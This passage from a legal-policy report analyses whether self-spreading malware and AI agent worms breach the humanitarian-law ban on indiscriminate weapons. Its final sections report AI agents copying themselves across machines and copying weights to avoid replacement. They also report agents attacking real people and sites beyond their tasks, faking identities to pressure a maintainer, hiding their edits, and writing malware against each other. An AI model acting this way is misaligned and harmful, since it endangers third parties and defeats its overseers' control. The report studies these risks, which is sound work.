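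GitHub, which owns the npm registry, could block the worm at a central point, which nobody could do against Stuxnet or NotPetya. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) says the company removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads that carried the malware's known markers. That ended the first wave but did not prevent new variants. In June 2026, one of them compromised at least 32 packages published under the name of the software company Red Hat.

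During the Iran war of 2026, TeamPCP released a worm known as CanisterWorm. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that it spread in March through badly secured cloud services and carried a payload designed to wipe machines set to Iran's time zone or to Farsi. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher who analysed the worm, said there was no reliable way to tell whether it had destroyed anything, and suspected that the group mainly wanted attention. Like Stuxnet, CanisterWorm checked its surroundings before causing damage. But the settings it looked for are shared by a whole population, so a hospital in Tehran would have matched as well as an army base.

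### What the design reveals about intent

Kaminska and colleagues argue that analysts who examine a worm can tell whether its makers tried to limit the harm. They compare Stuxnet with NotPetya. Stuxnet entered through one plant and five contractors known to work there, while NotPetya entered through software that thousands of organisations used. Both then spread automatically. On arrival, Stuxnet looked for particular equipment, while NotPetya attacked whatever it found.

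They would fault a designer for a worm that spreads with no check on its target, but not for the ability to spread alone. They quote the former US counterterrorism official Richard Clarke, who said Stuxnet seemed "written by or governed by a team of Washington lawyers". They therefore propose a non-binding norm for operations that IHL does not cover, under which states would review a worm's design before release and could criticise each other for breaches afterwards.

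This method is useful because it relies on evidence outsiders can get. Planners' files stay secret, but anyone who captures a copy of the code can look for a target check or an expiry date. The method is also fairly hard to cheat, since analysts would notice a check that did nothing.

Kaminska and colleagues go further and argue that the legal distinction between a weapon's nature and its use is meaningless for automated malware, because the design determines the use. Their own evidence suggests otherwise, since the attackers chose to release NotPetya through M.E.Doc and Stuxnet through the Natanz contractors, and those choices were part of the weapons' use. If someone had released the same NotPetya code on a sealed military network, it might not have destroyed any civilian files.

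Stuxnet's code shows great care over what the worm would damage, but less over where it would spread. Its expiry date fell three years after the earliest known sample of the later version. That date limited how long the worm would stay active, but it does not look like a serious attempt to keep Stuxnet inside one plant.

### Could their users aim them and limit their effects?

The table assumes that each release took place in an armed conflict and counted as an attack. The assessments are based on how the operators used each worm, which is close to the ICRC's standard of normal or expected use. On the narrowest reading of the law, all five worms would be lawful weapons, because someone could release any of them on a closed military network.

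| Worm | Reported reach | Limits it carried | Paragraph (b): could its users aim it? | Paragraph (c): could they limit its effects? | Missing fact that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | About 100,000 computers | Equipment check, expiry date | Yes | Yes for damage, doubtful for spread | Whether the operators expected the wider spread |
| WannaCry | 200,000 to over 300,000 computers | A web address that stopped new copies | No | No | What the web address was for |
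| NotPetya | Unknown, but over 50,000 machines at Maersk alone | None on targets | No | No | What the operators knew about links abroad |
| HermeticWizard | Unknown | Local addresses only | Probably | Probably | Which organisations it hit |
| Shai-Hulud | Hundreds of packages, computers unknown | None on targets | No | No, for versions that erase files | How many users lost files |

Stuxnet's users could clearly aim its payload. But if the Natanz plant was a civilian target rather than a military objective, attacking it was unlawful however precise the weapon was. Stuxnet's effects were limited enough to satisfy the ban if only harmful effects count. The case for its legality is weaker if users must confine the worm itself, and lawyers still dispute whether a harmless infection legally counts.

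WannaCry's web address could change the conclusion about whether the worm's effects could be limited only if its operators had built it as an off switch and were ready to use it. Even proof of that would help them little, because they let the worm run for hours while hospitals turned patients away. NotPetya fails both tests, whatever its operators knew about foreign networks, because it could not distinguish a ministry of defence from a hospital even inside Ukraine. What they knew matters more to whether they broke the proportionality rule and how responsible they are for the losses abroad.

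The verdict on HermeticWizard is the least certain because ESET did not name the victims. If they were military organisations, it may be the only one of the five that both stayed within its intended networks and struck lawful targets. If they were banks or local councils, its users aimed it accurately at civilians. That would breach the rule of distinction, but it would not make the worm an indiscriminate weapon.

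Shai-Hulud's operators can choose the first package to infect but not who installs it. Stealing passwords is probably not an attack under any government's definition except perhaps Pakistan's, so paragraphs (b) and (c) would not apply to most versions. They would apply to the versions that erase files, at least among states that treat lost data as damage. The operators don't control who receives those versions. In the May 2026 version, they also don't control when the worm starts deleting files, because that depends on what the victim does next.

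## What do the Tallinn Manual, the ICRC and governments say about malware that spreads?

The Tallinn Manual, the ICRC and at least four governments agree that a state at war may not release malware designed to spread damage uncontrollably through civilian networks. Most of them also accept that a worm does not break the law merely by copying itself. They disagree about how much disruption counts as damage, and say little about malware that spreads further than its designers intended.

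### Who wrote the Tallinn Manual

The Tallinn Manual consists of numbered rules, each with a commentary. Twenty scholars and practitioners spent three years on the first edition, the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare*. It appeared in 2013 with 95 rules. The 2017 edition, *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, added areas of law such as human rights and the law of the sea. Michael Schmitt directed both projects, and CCDCOE hosted them.

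Neither edition of the Tallinn Manual binds any state. According to the project page, CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual*, neither edition represents the views of NATO, the CCDCOE or the countries that fund it. Governments use the manual selectively. In 2023, Pakistan described the project as academic and non-binding, but added that the manual provides much guidance.

A third edition is under way, again with Schmitt as director. CCDCOE has invited experts worldwide to suggest changes to the 2017 rules based on what states have done and said since. According to the University of Reading, Schmitt said one reason for the revision was that governments are increasingly willing to take public positions. The centre does not appear to have published the new edition yet, so lawyers still use the 2017 text.

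### Rule 105: malware that is indiscriminate by nature

Rule 105 applies the tests of aim and effects in Article 51(4)(b) and (c) to cyber means and methods. The experts regard the rule as customary law in every kind of armed conflict.

The aim test does not require precision. The experts had in mind malware so unpredictable that nobody can tell whether it will hit a military computer or a protected one.

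Their example for the effects test is malware that a state can aim accurately at a military network. Once inside, it inevitably spreads to civilian networks and harms them, and the attacker cannot control this. Such malware breaks Rule 105 even if the attacker aims it accurately.

The commentary then narrows the effects test to harm serious enough to count as collateral damage. Harmless, inconvenient or annoying effects are irrelevant however far they spread. CCDCOE notes that the experts would not condemn "Stuxnet-like malware" that spreads widely into civilian systems but damages only specific enemy equipment. They also exempt a tool if its user can limit its effects "in particular circumstances".

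That last exemption could excuse almost any cyber tool. Schmitt and the other experts wrote in the 2013 edition that they had struggled to think of one that would break the rule, because even software that cannot tell one target from another could lawfully be used in a closed military network. They kept the rule because the technology was changing quickly. Their reasoning is hard to reconcile with their own example of malware that escapes from a military network, since that malware would also be contained if the network had no outside connection.

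The commentary doesn't specify how certain the escape must be, but "inevitably" sets a high threshold. In Scenario 28, another of CCDCOE's fictional cases, planners see a moderate likelihood that their malware will spread beyond its target. If it does, it will have the same effect on one civilian console in the enemy state and many in a third country. The malware would probably satisfy Rule 105 because its escape is not inevitable, but the planners would still have to weigh the possible damage under the proportionality rule.

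Leiden Law Blog's *Cyber warfare the definition challenge*, which draws on a paper in CCDCOE's *Tallinn Papers* series, adds that the indiscriminate effects must be foreseeable. This requirement makes sense for judging a planner, who can only act on what is knowable, but less sense for judging a weapon's nature, because the least predictable software would be the hardest to condemn.

The experts' best-known disagreement in this area is over when a computer that has stopped working counts as damaged. An expert who requires broken hardware will find far fewer worms unlawful under Rule 105 than one who also counts a computer that needs its software reinstalled.

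### Rule 111: a lawful tool released carelessly

Rule 111 regulates attacks rather than tools and, like Article 51(4)(a), prohibits an attack that the attacker does not direct at a lawful target.

In the experts' example, an attacker hides a damaging program in a picture on a public website, knowing that both soldiers and civilians visit it. The program harms anyone who opens the page on a vulnerable computer. The attacker could have sent the same program to a military computer alone, so the program may be a lawful weapon, but putting it on the website is an indiscriminate attack. To judge a real case, the experts would look at the system that received the malware, the type of tool, the quality of the planning and any sign that the operator did not care who it hit.

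NotPetya shows why the two rules need to be separate. The people who deployed it could argue under Rule 105 that the code would have been lawful on a sealed military network. That argument does not help them under Rule 111, because they released the code through accounting software that thousands of civilian organisations used.

Rules 105 and 111 may still not prohibit a state from aiming a worm at a military network that it knows has a civilian connection. The state has directed the attack at a lawful target, which satisfies Rule 111. It can argue that the worm also satisfies Rule 105 if the worm's effects could be limited on some other network. Only the rules on proportionality and precautions would then restrain the attack, although the experts' example of escaping malware suggests that they would have wanted Rule 105 to apply.

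### Scenario 10: a precise payload and a careless route

The worm in CCDCOE's Scenario 10 sabotages military maintenance equipment. In laboratory tests, it also briefly slowed every computer it infected. Kubo Mačák, an international lawyer, wrote the legal analysis.

Mačák finds that no treaty or customary rule prohibits any particular cyber capability, so the general rules apply. The rule against unnecessary suffering is irrelevant because nobody expects the malware to injure people, so the relevant rule is the ban on indiscriminate weapons.

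The malware passes the aim test because it damages only equipment that would normally be a military objective. The effects test is harder because the state does not fully control where the malware goes. Mačák's answer depends on whether the effects on civilian computers, considered separately from the sabotage, would amount to attacks, and a merely inconvenient slowdown would not.

On the facts given, the malware is probably lawful. Mačák adds that an effective off switch would strengthen this conclusion, because the state could stop the malware if it began to spread in an unexpected way.

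The reasoning is sound, but it depends on evidence that the state may not have. A laboratory test shows how the malware affects the computers tested, but old hospital scanners and factory controllers on the civilian internet may react differently. An off switch also works only on copies that can receive the signal. For example, the web address that acted as WannaCry's off switch did not protect networks that blocked access to it.

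### The ICRC's position since 2019

In November 2019 the ICRC submitted a position paper on cyber operations in armed conflict to the UN's talks on information security. The ICRC considers a cyber capability unlawful if it qualifies as a weapon and is by nature indiscriminate. It also says the bans on indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks apply to any cyber operation that amounts to an attack.

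The ICRC does not regard every cyber tool as indiscriminate. Some have spread by themselves and harmed widely used systems, but the ICRC points out that this did not happen by chance, because designers usually have to build in the ability to spread. Attacking a particular target may also require custom-made software, which is difficult to use on a large scale. The ICRC concludes that states can design cyber operations to affect only specific targets.

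It adds that technical precision does not make an operation lawful. Malware that disables only one chosen hospital is discriminate in the engineering sense, but using it that way is a war crime.

*Twenty years on* (2022), an article that expands on the ICRC's paper, notes that the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia have all disclosed using cyber operations in the war against the Islamic State group. This supports the ICRC's refusal to condemn such operations as a class, though governments are more likely to disclose the ones that went well.

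In 2023 two ICRC advisers published rules for civilian hackers. One rule prohibits them from using malware that spreads automatically and damages military and civilian objects indiscriminately. Malware must do both to break this rule, so a worm that spreads automatically but damages only an air-defence computer does not break it.

The ICRC, however, counts more effects as damage than most of the Tallinn experts do. According to CCDCOE, the ICRC treats any operation designed to disable a computer or network as an attack, even if nothing physically breaks. It would therefore object to a worm that disables civilian computers as it spreads, even if their owners could restart them the next day. In a 2021 report, the ICRC recommended that militaries build off switches into their cyber tools.

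The ICRC's point about design may be out of date for AI agents. In 2019 a program copied itself only if somebody had written a routine for copying. An agent with general-purpose tools might copy itself without such a routine, because copying helps it reach its goal.

### The 2024 Red Cross and Red Crescent resolution

In October 2024, the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent adopted by consensus a resolution on protecting civilians from digital operations in armed conflict. Its members are the states party to the Geneva Conventions and the organisations of the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement. The resolution restates that IHL, including the ban on indiscriminate attacks, protects civilians against the risks of such operations. It also stresses the importance of protecting infrastructure that serves several countries, such as undersea cables.

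The resolution does not bind states. It is useful mainly as evidence that governments accept that the ban on indiscriminate attacks covers software. It does not settle whether disabling a computer is an attack, so nobody can use it to decide whether a particular worm is lawful.

### The US manual's example of a banned virus

The United States has given the clearest official example of malware that is unlawful as a weapon. In its law of war manual, the Department of Defense concludes that the law would prohibit a destructive virus "programmed to spread and destroy uncontrollably within civilian internet systems" as an inherently indiscriminate weapon.

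That example dates from the manual's first edition in June 2015. The department last revised the manual in July 2023, but the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) found no substantive change to the chapter on cyber operations, which had not changed since December 2016, so the example remains the department's position.

The manual is firmer than an earlier US submission to a UN expert group, from 2012–13, which said only that such a virus "might" be indiscriminate. But the submission also argued more broadly that some cyber tools may be indiscriminate because nobody can predict or control their effects on an interconnected network, and it compared these tools to biological weapons. On this reasoning, unpredictability counts against a weapon, whereas the foreseeability requirement that Leiden Law Blog describes would make it a defence.

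The example is also hard to reconcile with the department's own general test, under which a weapon is unlawful only if nobody can use it in accordance with distinction and proportionality. Someone could comply with both rules by releasing a virus that destroys everything it reaches on a closed military network. The most likely explanation is that the virus in the example is programmed for civilian systems, so its unlawful target is part of its design. That would make the example much narrower than it looks, because a state could answer that it built its own virus for military networks.

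The US Department of Defense also excludes many side effects from the proportionality assessment. Planners generally need not count minor, brief disruptions of civilian internet services, or the resulting losses to businesses in the enemy country that cannot trade online. An operation that causes nothing worse is generally not an attack, and a commander may even direct it at civilians if it is militarily necessary, but it should not inconvenience civilians or people in neutral countries unnecessarily. Under this approach, a worm that briefly slows a million home computers to reach one headquarters might cause unnecessary inconvenience, but it would not be an indiscriminate weapon.

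### France, Germany and Costa Rica

France came closest to describing a worm. Its 2019 statement, reproduced in CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)*, condemns malware that deliberately reproduces and spreads "with no possible control or reversibility" and is therefore likely to do significant damage to critical civilian systems. The French defence ministry believes that designers can avoid this by making the malware activate only on a network they have already broken into and identified, or by setting a time for it to deactivate.

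The word "critical" could leave out a worm that wipes family photographs from thousands of home computers. But France separately prohibits cyber attacks whose effects the attacker cannot contain, and it protects civilian data, so it would probably object to that worm too.

In 2021 the German government said that viruses designed to spread their harmful effects uncontrollably cannot properly distinguish between military and civilian systems, and that using them is an indiscriminate attack. But it sees no breach of the principle of distinction if malware reaches many civilian systems and harms only one chosen military target. This closely follows the Tallinn experts' example of Stuxnet-like malware, so at least one government has adopted that part of the manual.

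In 2023, Costa Rica condemned uncontrolled viruses in almost the same words as Germany, but without Germany's exception for malware with a precise payload. It expects attackers to understand how a target network connects to others before they act, and suggests technical limits such as off switches and geographical boundaries. It also wants attackers to assess military status at the lowest practical level, which may mean a single computer, cable or router. An attacker who follows this advice cannot simply call a whole network military and release a worm into it.

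The four governments place the violation in different parts of the law. Only the United States calls the virus a prohibited weapon. Germany and Costa Rica describe its release as an indiscriminate attack, though their reason, that the virus cannot distinguish between systems, is about the weapon itself. France discusses such malware under precautions and calls its use contrary to IHL. All four would condemn the same release, but only the US wording would clearly require a lawyer to reject the virus before anyone used it.

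### How many governments are silent?

No one seems to have published a count of the states that have not addressed uncontrolled spread. Temple Law School's *A Victim’s Perspective on International Law in Cyberspace* put the number of national statements on cyber operations at about three dozen when Costa Rica published its own, and others have followed. Besides the four governments above, a few states address closely related issues. Finland, for example, wants assessments of a cyber tool's capacity for harm to include its foreseeable indirect effects, and Brazil insists that cyber attacks must not be indiscriminate.

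Many other statements are more general. In the extracts in CCDCOE's *International humanitarian law (jus in bello)*, Estonia, Japan and New Zealand affirm that principles such as distinction and proportionality apply to cyber operations. When a government does not mention worms, it is harder to prove that states agree on how the ban applies to software, though its silence does not mean it has rejected the ban. Four governments are far too few to establish a customary rule about worms.

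### Machines the worm cannot identify

A spreading program will reach computers whose owner or purpose it cannot determine. When there is doubt, France, Germany and Brazil presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes is civilian. France expressly rejects the Tallinn experts' approach, which would let an attacker treat such an object as military after a careful assessment.

Under the French approach, a programmer should write the payload to stay off unless the worm has positive evidence that the machine is military. The Tallinn approach leaves more room for judgment, which a commander can exercise but a simple worm cannot. The United States added a presumption of civilian status to its manual in 2023. The Lieber Institute considers the effect on cyber operations unclear, because civilians own or share nearly everything on the internet.

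### Copies in neutral countries

A harmless copy of a worm in a neutral country may be lawful under Rule 105 but still violate the law of neutrality. The US Department of Defense would let a warring state send even a cyber weapon through a neutral country's public networks if it has no destructive effects there. CCDCOE's text of the French position also allows routing that has no effects in the neutral country. However, France says warring states may not take control of a neutral state's computer systems to carry out operations. A worm that runs on a neutral computer and spreads from it seems closer to taking control than to passing through.

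The African Union is stricter. Under its position, published in CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*, any unauthorised access by a state to computers on foreign territory is unlawful, with no minimum level of harm. An operation against one country may also breach the sovereignty of a third country if it impairs computers there. On this view, every copy of a state's worm in a neutral African country violates that country's sovereignty, even if the copy does nothing. This violation does not make the worm an indiscriminate weapon.

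### How much disruption is too much?

Scenario 10 depends on whether the side effects of spreading would count as attacks on their own. The answer varies with how each government defines an attack. The table applies those definitions to what a worm might do to a civilian computer on its way to a military target.

| Effect on the civilian computer | Tallinn experts | United States | France | Costa Rica |
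|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a copy that does nothing | No | No | No | No |
| Slows down for a few minutes | No | Generally not | No | No, unless it stops working |
| Stops working, then recovers by itself | Probably not | Generally not, if brief | No | Yes |
| Needs its software reinstalled | Disputed | No fixed answer | Yes | Yes |
| Needs new hardware | Yes, for most | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All the definitions count malware that physically damages hardware as an attack, and none counts a dormant copy. They disagree about effects between these two, so the same worm could be lawful under the United States' definition and unlawful under Costa Rica's. Most disruptive malware probably falls in this middle range, because software that overloads or crashes a computer seldom damages it physically.

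Scenario 10's approach suggests that if a two-minute delay on one computer is a mere inconvenience, the same delay on a million computers is still not an attack. But some of those computers will probably be in ambulance dispatch centres, where a two-minute delay can kill someone. The law already requires planners to consider foreseeable indirect harm, so a reviewer should consider the machines where a delay would do the most harm, not only the average machine. None of the four governments explains how to add up small disruptions that are each harmless on their own.

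### Malware that was not meant to escape

The official examples mostly describe malware intended to spread out of control. The American virus is "programmed" to destroy uncontrollably, the German and Costa Rican viruses are "designed" to spread that way, and the French malware reproduces "deliberately". A designer who includes an expiry date that fails, or who overlooks a connection between networks, does not intend the malware to spread out of control.

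Under these statements, such a mistake would normally raise questions about precautions rather than about the weapon itself. That approach is reasonable for a worm with fixed code, because its developers can test the expiry date and study how the worm spreads. It works less well for an AI agent whose developers give it a goal and let the model choose how to reach it. They may be unable to say where the agent will stop, even if they didn't design it to spread uncontrollably. Of these statements, only the 2012–13 US submission clearly covers that case, because it condemns tools whose effects nobody can predict or control, whatever their designers intended.

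## Can AI agents already spread and act on their own?

In laboratory tests, AI agents have copied themselves from machine to machine for days without human help. The machines were easy to break into, and nobody was defending them. Other agents have attacked real people and organisations that no one had told them to attack. No agent in the incidents below did both outside a laboratory.

### A week on a test network

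The fullest evidence on spread comes from *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by a team from the University of Toronto and three other institutions. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. They released a worm of this kind from one attacking machine and left it alone for a week. Over 15 runs, it took administrator control of 23.1 machines on average and put a working copy of itself on 20.4. Those copies made further copies, for up to seven generations.

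The paper also gives the share of the network that the worm broke into as 73.8 per cent, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 per cent. The higher figure matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, which is the average number of weaknesses the worm correctly identified.

The worm used an open-weight model from 2025, which anyone can download and run. The model fits on a single high-end graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. When the worm took over a machine with such a chip, it installed the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their queries to the installed model. The attacker therefore pays nothing extra for each new infection, and no AI company can stop the worm by closing an account.

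Three of the weaknesses the worm exploited became public only in 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm found the published security notices during the run and worked out attacks from them. Nobody testing the worm before those notices appeared could have listed those attacks.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, estimates that a single attack by the worm had roughly a 37 per cent chance of succeeding, based on its success rates for finding a weakness (about 80 per cent), exploiting it (53 per cent) and copying itself (88 per cent). The worm did much better over a week because its copies kept returning to machines that earlier attempts had failed to infect.

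The researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine, and no machine ran software that actively defends against intruders. They acknowledge that this is artificial, since a real network mixes weak machines with well-protected ones. They also gave the worm no way to hide. The experiment is good evidence that a freely available model can get into many kinds of weak machine, but not that the worm could find the few weak machines on a well-run network or go unnoticed there.

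### Carrying the model along

An agent that doesn't depend on anyone else's computers has to take its model with it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the research group Palisade measured how often agents could do this. Each agent had to break into a machine, install a model there and get the new copy to answer questions.

The success rate rose steeply between generations of models. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, completed the task in 6 per cent of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed it in 81 per cent. Agents based on Qwen, a family of open-weight models, copied their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Agents based on Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen's instead.

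Palisade's rates leave out the runs in which a model refused the task. The last column below counts refusals as failures.

| Model | Weights it copied | Success, without refusals | Success, refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% (2 of 36) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 16% (6 of 37) | 14% (6 of 43) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% (29 of 36) | 73% (29 of 40) |
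| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 0% (0 of 85) | 0% (0 of 127) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% (12 of 82) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% (9 of 124) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% (16 of 59) |

The samples are small, so the percentages are rough, but the rise from two successes to 29 is too large to be chance. Although GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, refusals are a weak safeguard because someone who wanted a worm could switch to a model that refuses less.

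Palisade also tested whether a copy could copy itself again. The researchers gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the Finnish copy spread to India, all in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was working when the researchers ended the experiment.

Such a chain would often fail. In separate tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19 per cent at the first machine, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. If each result is independent of the others, a chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand tries. But a real worm could try many times, as the Toronto worm did.

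Palisade's targets were also easier than the Toronto team's. Each had one simple weakness and no defences, and the researchers had chosen the next target in advance, so the agents never had to search for one.

### Able to replicate, or inclined to?

Palisade told its agents to replicate. The evidence is mixed on whether agents would do so without being told. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that the success rate on its replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, but it saw no spontaneous attempts to replicate.

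Palisade's paper cites two studies in which models tried to copy themselves. In one, more than half of the models tried when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computer cluster. In the other, models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after researchers told them they would be replaced.

An AI agent's tendency to spread without being told to hardly matters when a state builds it as a worm, because the operator instructs it to spread. That tendency matters more in an agent that nobody meant to spread.

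Anthropic and OpenAI have given replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Palisade, Anthropic removed it in 2026 from the list of capabilities that trigger one level of stricter safeguards. OpenAI reclassified it as a subject for research, so it no longer delays a model's release.

### Household devices

Both experiments needed powerful chips found mostly in data centres and large organisations. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study published by Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a worm could run on cheap household devices instead.

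The researchers first checked whether such devices could run a useful model at all. They split a model with 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The model worked, but it produced only 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, a second (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*), so a paragraph of 100 tokens takes more than four minutes.

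In a separate test, Zhou and Freeman put a worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them, so they could not yet spread. GLM-5.2 is larger than the models meant to run on household devices.

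Zhou and Freeman expect small models to close this gap and match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. According to Nolan, when some small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a new copy rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. The researchers think the number of infected devices would double every few days, which is slow for a worm.

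Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, rejected the study's conclusion. He objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents were told to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Other critics, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), add that the model controlling the worm did not run on the infected devices.

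The missing password is the most serious of these objections, because much of a worm's task is breaking in. Zhou and Freeman accept the point. As Saxton notes, they call their results an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The instruction to spread is a weaker objection, at least for military use, because a state would give the same instruction.

In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less new than it seems. A worm that could cope with a device its author had never seen would be new, however. Zhou and Freeman report that a model with nine billion parameters got itself running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried.

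### Would it work against defenders?

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". Quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, O'Reilly valued Palisade's research but thought the results might look far less alarming on a company network with even moderate monitoring. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, called the system "more a worm with a planner attached".

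Sceptics also point to the size of the models. A model with 27 billion parameters is about 54 gigabytes at the usual precision and well over ten gigabytes when compressed, while WannaCry was a few megabytes. Anyone watching a network would have a good chance of noticing tens of gigabytes arriving at a machine that normally receives little data.

The Toronto worm's design partly addresses this. Most machines didn't need to hold the model because they could send their queries to the few that did. But those queries also create network traffic, and a worm on an isolated network would still have to bring the model in once.

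These objections are more reassuring for well-defended organisations than for others. The Toronto team planted unpatched software and poor settings of the kind they say are still common on company networks. If an army's network is better guarded than a clinic's, an escaped agent would spread more easily through civilian networks than through its intended targets. That would make it harder to limit the weapon's effects as IHL requires.

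Criminals had made modest use of the technology by mid-2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a researcher who said much of the AI-made malware in the wild was not very good. Criminals were limited by their skill, not by a lack of interest.

### Attacks on targets nobody chose

Several tests in 2026 went wrong when agents acted against people and systems outside their task.

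The best-documented case is in AISI's *Incident Report*. In July 2026 the institute set agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. After someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

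This all happened between 25 and 28 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the 28th and stopped every run within an hour. The institute found no resulting harm, but it says the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow.

AISI had made the conditions permissive by giving the agents internet access and switching off the filters that developers use to block dangerous behaviour, so no agent had to escape from anything. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task was impossible within its limits. But the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

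It is unclear whether Mythos 5 treated its targets as real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the exercise. It also attacked in many situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This should worry operators who rely on an agent to recognise civilians, because the agent may be able to recognise them and still attack.

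Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer model made such attacks more often than its two predecessors. The filters were again off, and every action was simulated.

Anthropic found four earlier incidents in its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it, and it broke into real systems. *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026) adds that one model uploaded malware that 15 systems downloaded and ran.

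Those cases are relevant to the closed-network defence for worms. The testers mistakenly believed their network was closed and told the agent so, and the agent acted on that information. Anthropic initially missed one of the four incidents, which happened in January 2026, and found it only in August.

OpenAI's agents also caused problems during more routine work. *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reports findings by the research group Transluce and Australia's disclosure that one agent had reached non-public government information. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) lists a US data site and the University of New Mexico among the other targets. *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a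 small German wiki over three months and resisted the moderator's efforts to remove them. OpenAI either did not notice the edits or did not stop them during that time.

### Agents that sabotaged one another

In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, replication and unrequested attacks occurred together on a test machine. According to *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other*, a summary by Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, several agents worked on the same virtual machine, each instructed to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. None knew that the others existed.

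The agents noticed changes that conflicted with their own work. Within four hours they had written self-replicating malware to use against each other. They also disabled user accounts, shut down the other agents' programs and tried to hide malicious code.

In 2019 the ICRC could assume that designers usually had to build in the ability to spread. Here, nobody had asked for malware of any kind, but the agents built that ability themselves to finish an ordinary programming job. A single test on one machine does not establish how often this would happen elsewhere.

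### How much damage do experts expect?

Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records to estimate the danger. Their report, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2026), had only 17 to 21 respondents in each survey round.

The survey was about people who build data-destroying worms with help from AI, not AI agents that act on their own. According to Halstead and Righetti, a shortage of "elite exploits" holds such people back. These are attacks that work on widely used software, need no action by the victim and give the attacker extensive control. They asked respondents to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such an exploit within three months, using open-weight models with no safeguards.

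Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. In a separate calculation covering only the first major attack, the increase was $1–10 billion a year.

Halstead and Righetti ask readers to treat these figures as orders of magnitude, which seems right given about 20 respondents and little data on past worms. The estimates are also conditional on an ability that the median expert expected only in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. Both dates predate Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider them conservative. The figures measure economic loss, much of which would not count as civilian damage under the law of war's proportionality rule.

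Respondents also considered keeping the models private and protected, or giving defenders a four-month head start before an open release. The median expert and the median forecaster thought each remedy would reduce the risk, though respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted that four months would be enough.

### Use in war

There appears to be no publicly known case of a state releasing a self-propagating AI agent in war. The experiments took place in laboratories, and the agents that attacked real targets belonged to companies and testers, not to armed forces.

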